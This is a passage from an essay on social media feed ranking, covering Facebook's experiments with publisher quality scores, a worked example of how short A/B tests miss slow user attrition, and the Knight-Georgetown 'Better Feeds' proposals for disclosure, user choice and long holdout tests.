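A better experience doesn't always bring in more revenue, either. Facebook once turned off its ranking for a test, which made the experience worse but made Facebook more money, according to the headline of Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Advertising can therefore reward a bad feed even when it isn't ranked by engagement.

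Ranking feeds by principles faces obstacles besides money. Shortly after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers. CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

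According to people who spoke to Roose and colleagues, Facebook's policy staff also restricted a tool that demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments, because it would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments and that opponents could get a page demoted by flooding it with abuse. Both accounts may be partly true. Any principle that bears on politics will at some point affect one side more than the other, and a company that expects to be punished for this has a reason to prefer ranking by clicks, which at least looks neutral.

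### When a gain turns into a loss

The best commercial argument for ranking feeds better is that clickbait slowly drives people away, as the delayed results of Facebook's and YouTube's quality tests suggest.

A small calculation shows why a short test can miss this. Suppose a change makes each user spend 2% more time on the platform, but raises the share who leave for good from 1.0% to 1.2% a month. After m months, total use compared with what it would have been is:

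relative use = 1.02 × (0.988 ÷ 0.990)^m

At first this is 1.02, so a two-week A/B test shows a clear gain. It drops below 1 after ten months, but the accumulated losses don't outweigh the early gains until late in the second year. By then, the team that launched the change may have collected its bonus and moved on to other work.

These numbers are invented, and the evidence for real platforms is thin. Facebook's and YouTube's results became known through a workshop whose participants chose what to share. A company whose long-running tests found that clickbait was good for business would have had little reason to mention it. People may also stay for a long time on a platform whose feed annoys them if all their friends are there.

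### The Better Feeds proposals

Moehring, Cooper and 14 other experts wrote *Better Feeds* for the Knight-Georgetown Institute to change these incentives. Three of the 16, including Jonathan Stray, also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The group argues that laws requiring chronological feeds offer a false choice, since there are better options. It makes three main demands of platforms:

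- **Disclosure.** Platforms should publish the data and weights they use to rank posts, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they judge the teams that design the ranking.
- **Choice.** Users should be able to choose between rankings, at least one of which aims at long-term value. This kind of ranking should be the default for minors. Outside the United States, where the group saw fewer legal constraints on its advice, it should be the default for everyone.
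- **Long tests.** Platforms should continuously run holdout experiments, in which a group of users doesn't receive changes to the ranking for at least 12 months. They should publish the overall results, and independent auditors should check them.

The rule about judging teams is the most original. The disclosure would show when a company tells the public that it values people's well-being but promotes engineers for raising daily use. X already publishes its weights, but they don't show what its engineers must achieve to be promoted.

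Holdouts would directly address slow losses. In the invented example, a 12-month test would detect the decline only in the last two months, and the total for the year would still show a gain. Like the experiments on beliefs, a holdout can't detect changes in what people post. The group without the changes would also miss real improvements for a year, so a platform would need exceptions for fixes that protect people from fraud or abuse.

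Defining "long-term value" is a harder problem. The two obvious measures, continued use and survey answers, have the weaknesses described in the previous section. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise the measure, but under these proposals the company would still choose it.

The group also argues that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others, and cites a long comment on someone's post as a strong and fairly clear signal. That is doubtful for political posts, given the confrontation effect and Facebook's experience with its 2018 formula. The group's other examples, a survey answer and a purchase, would be safer.

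Governments also face limits. American courts are still working out how far the First Amendment protects a platform's ranking choices, and opponents have challenged many of the state laws on social media algorithms. Requiring a company to publish test results interferes less with what it shows people than regulating how it ranks posts, so it may be wiser to start by requiring the test results.
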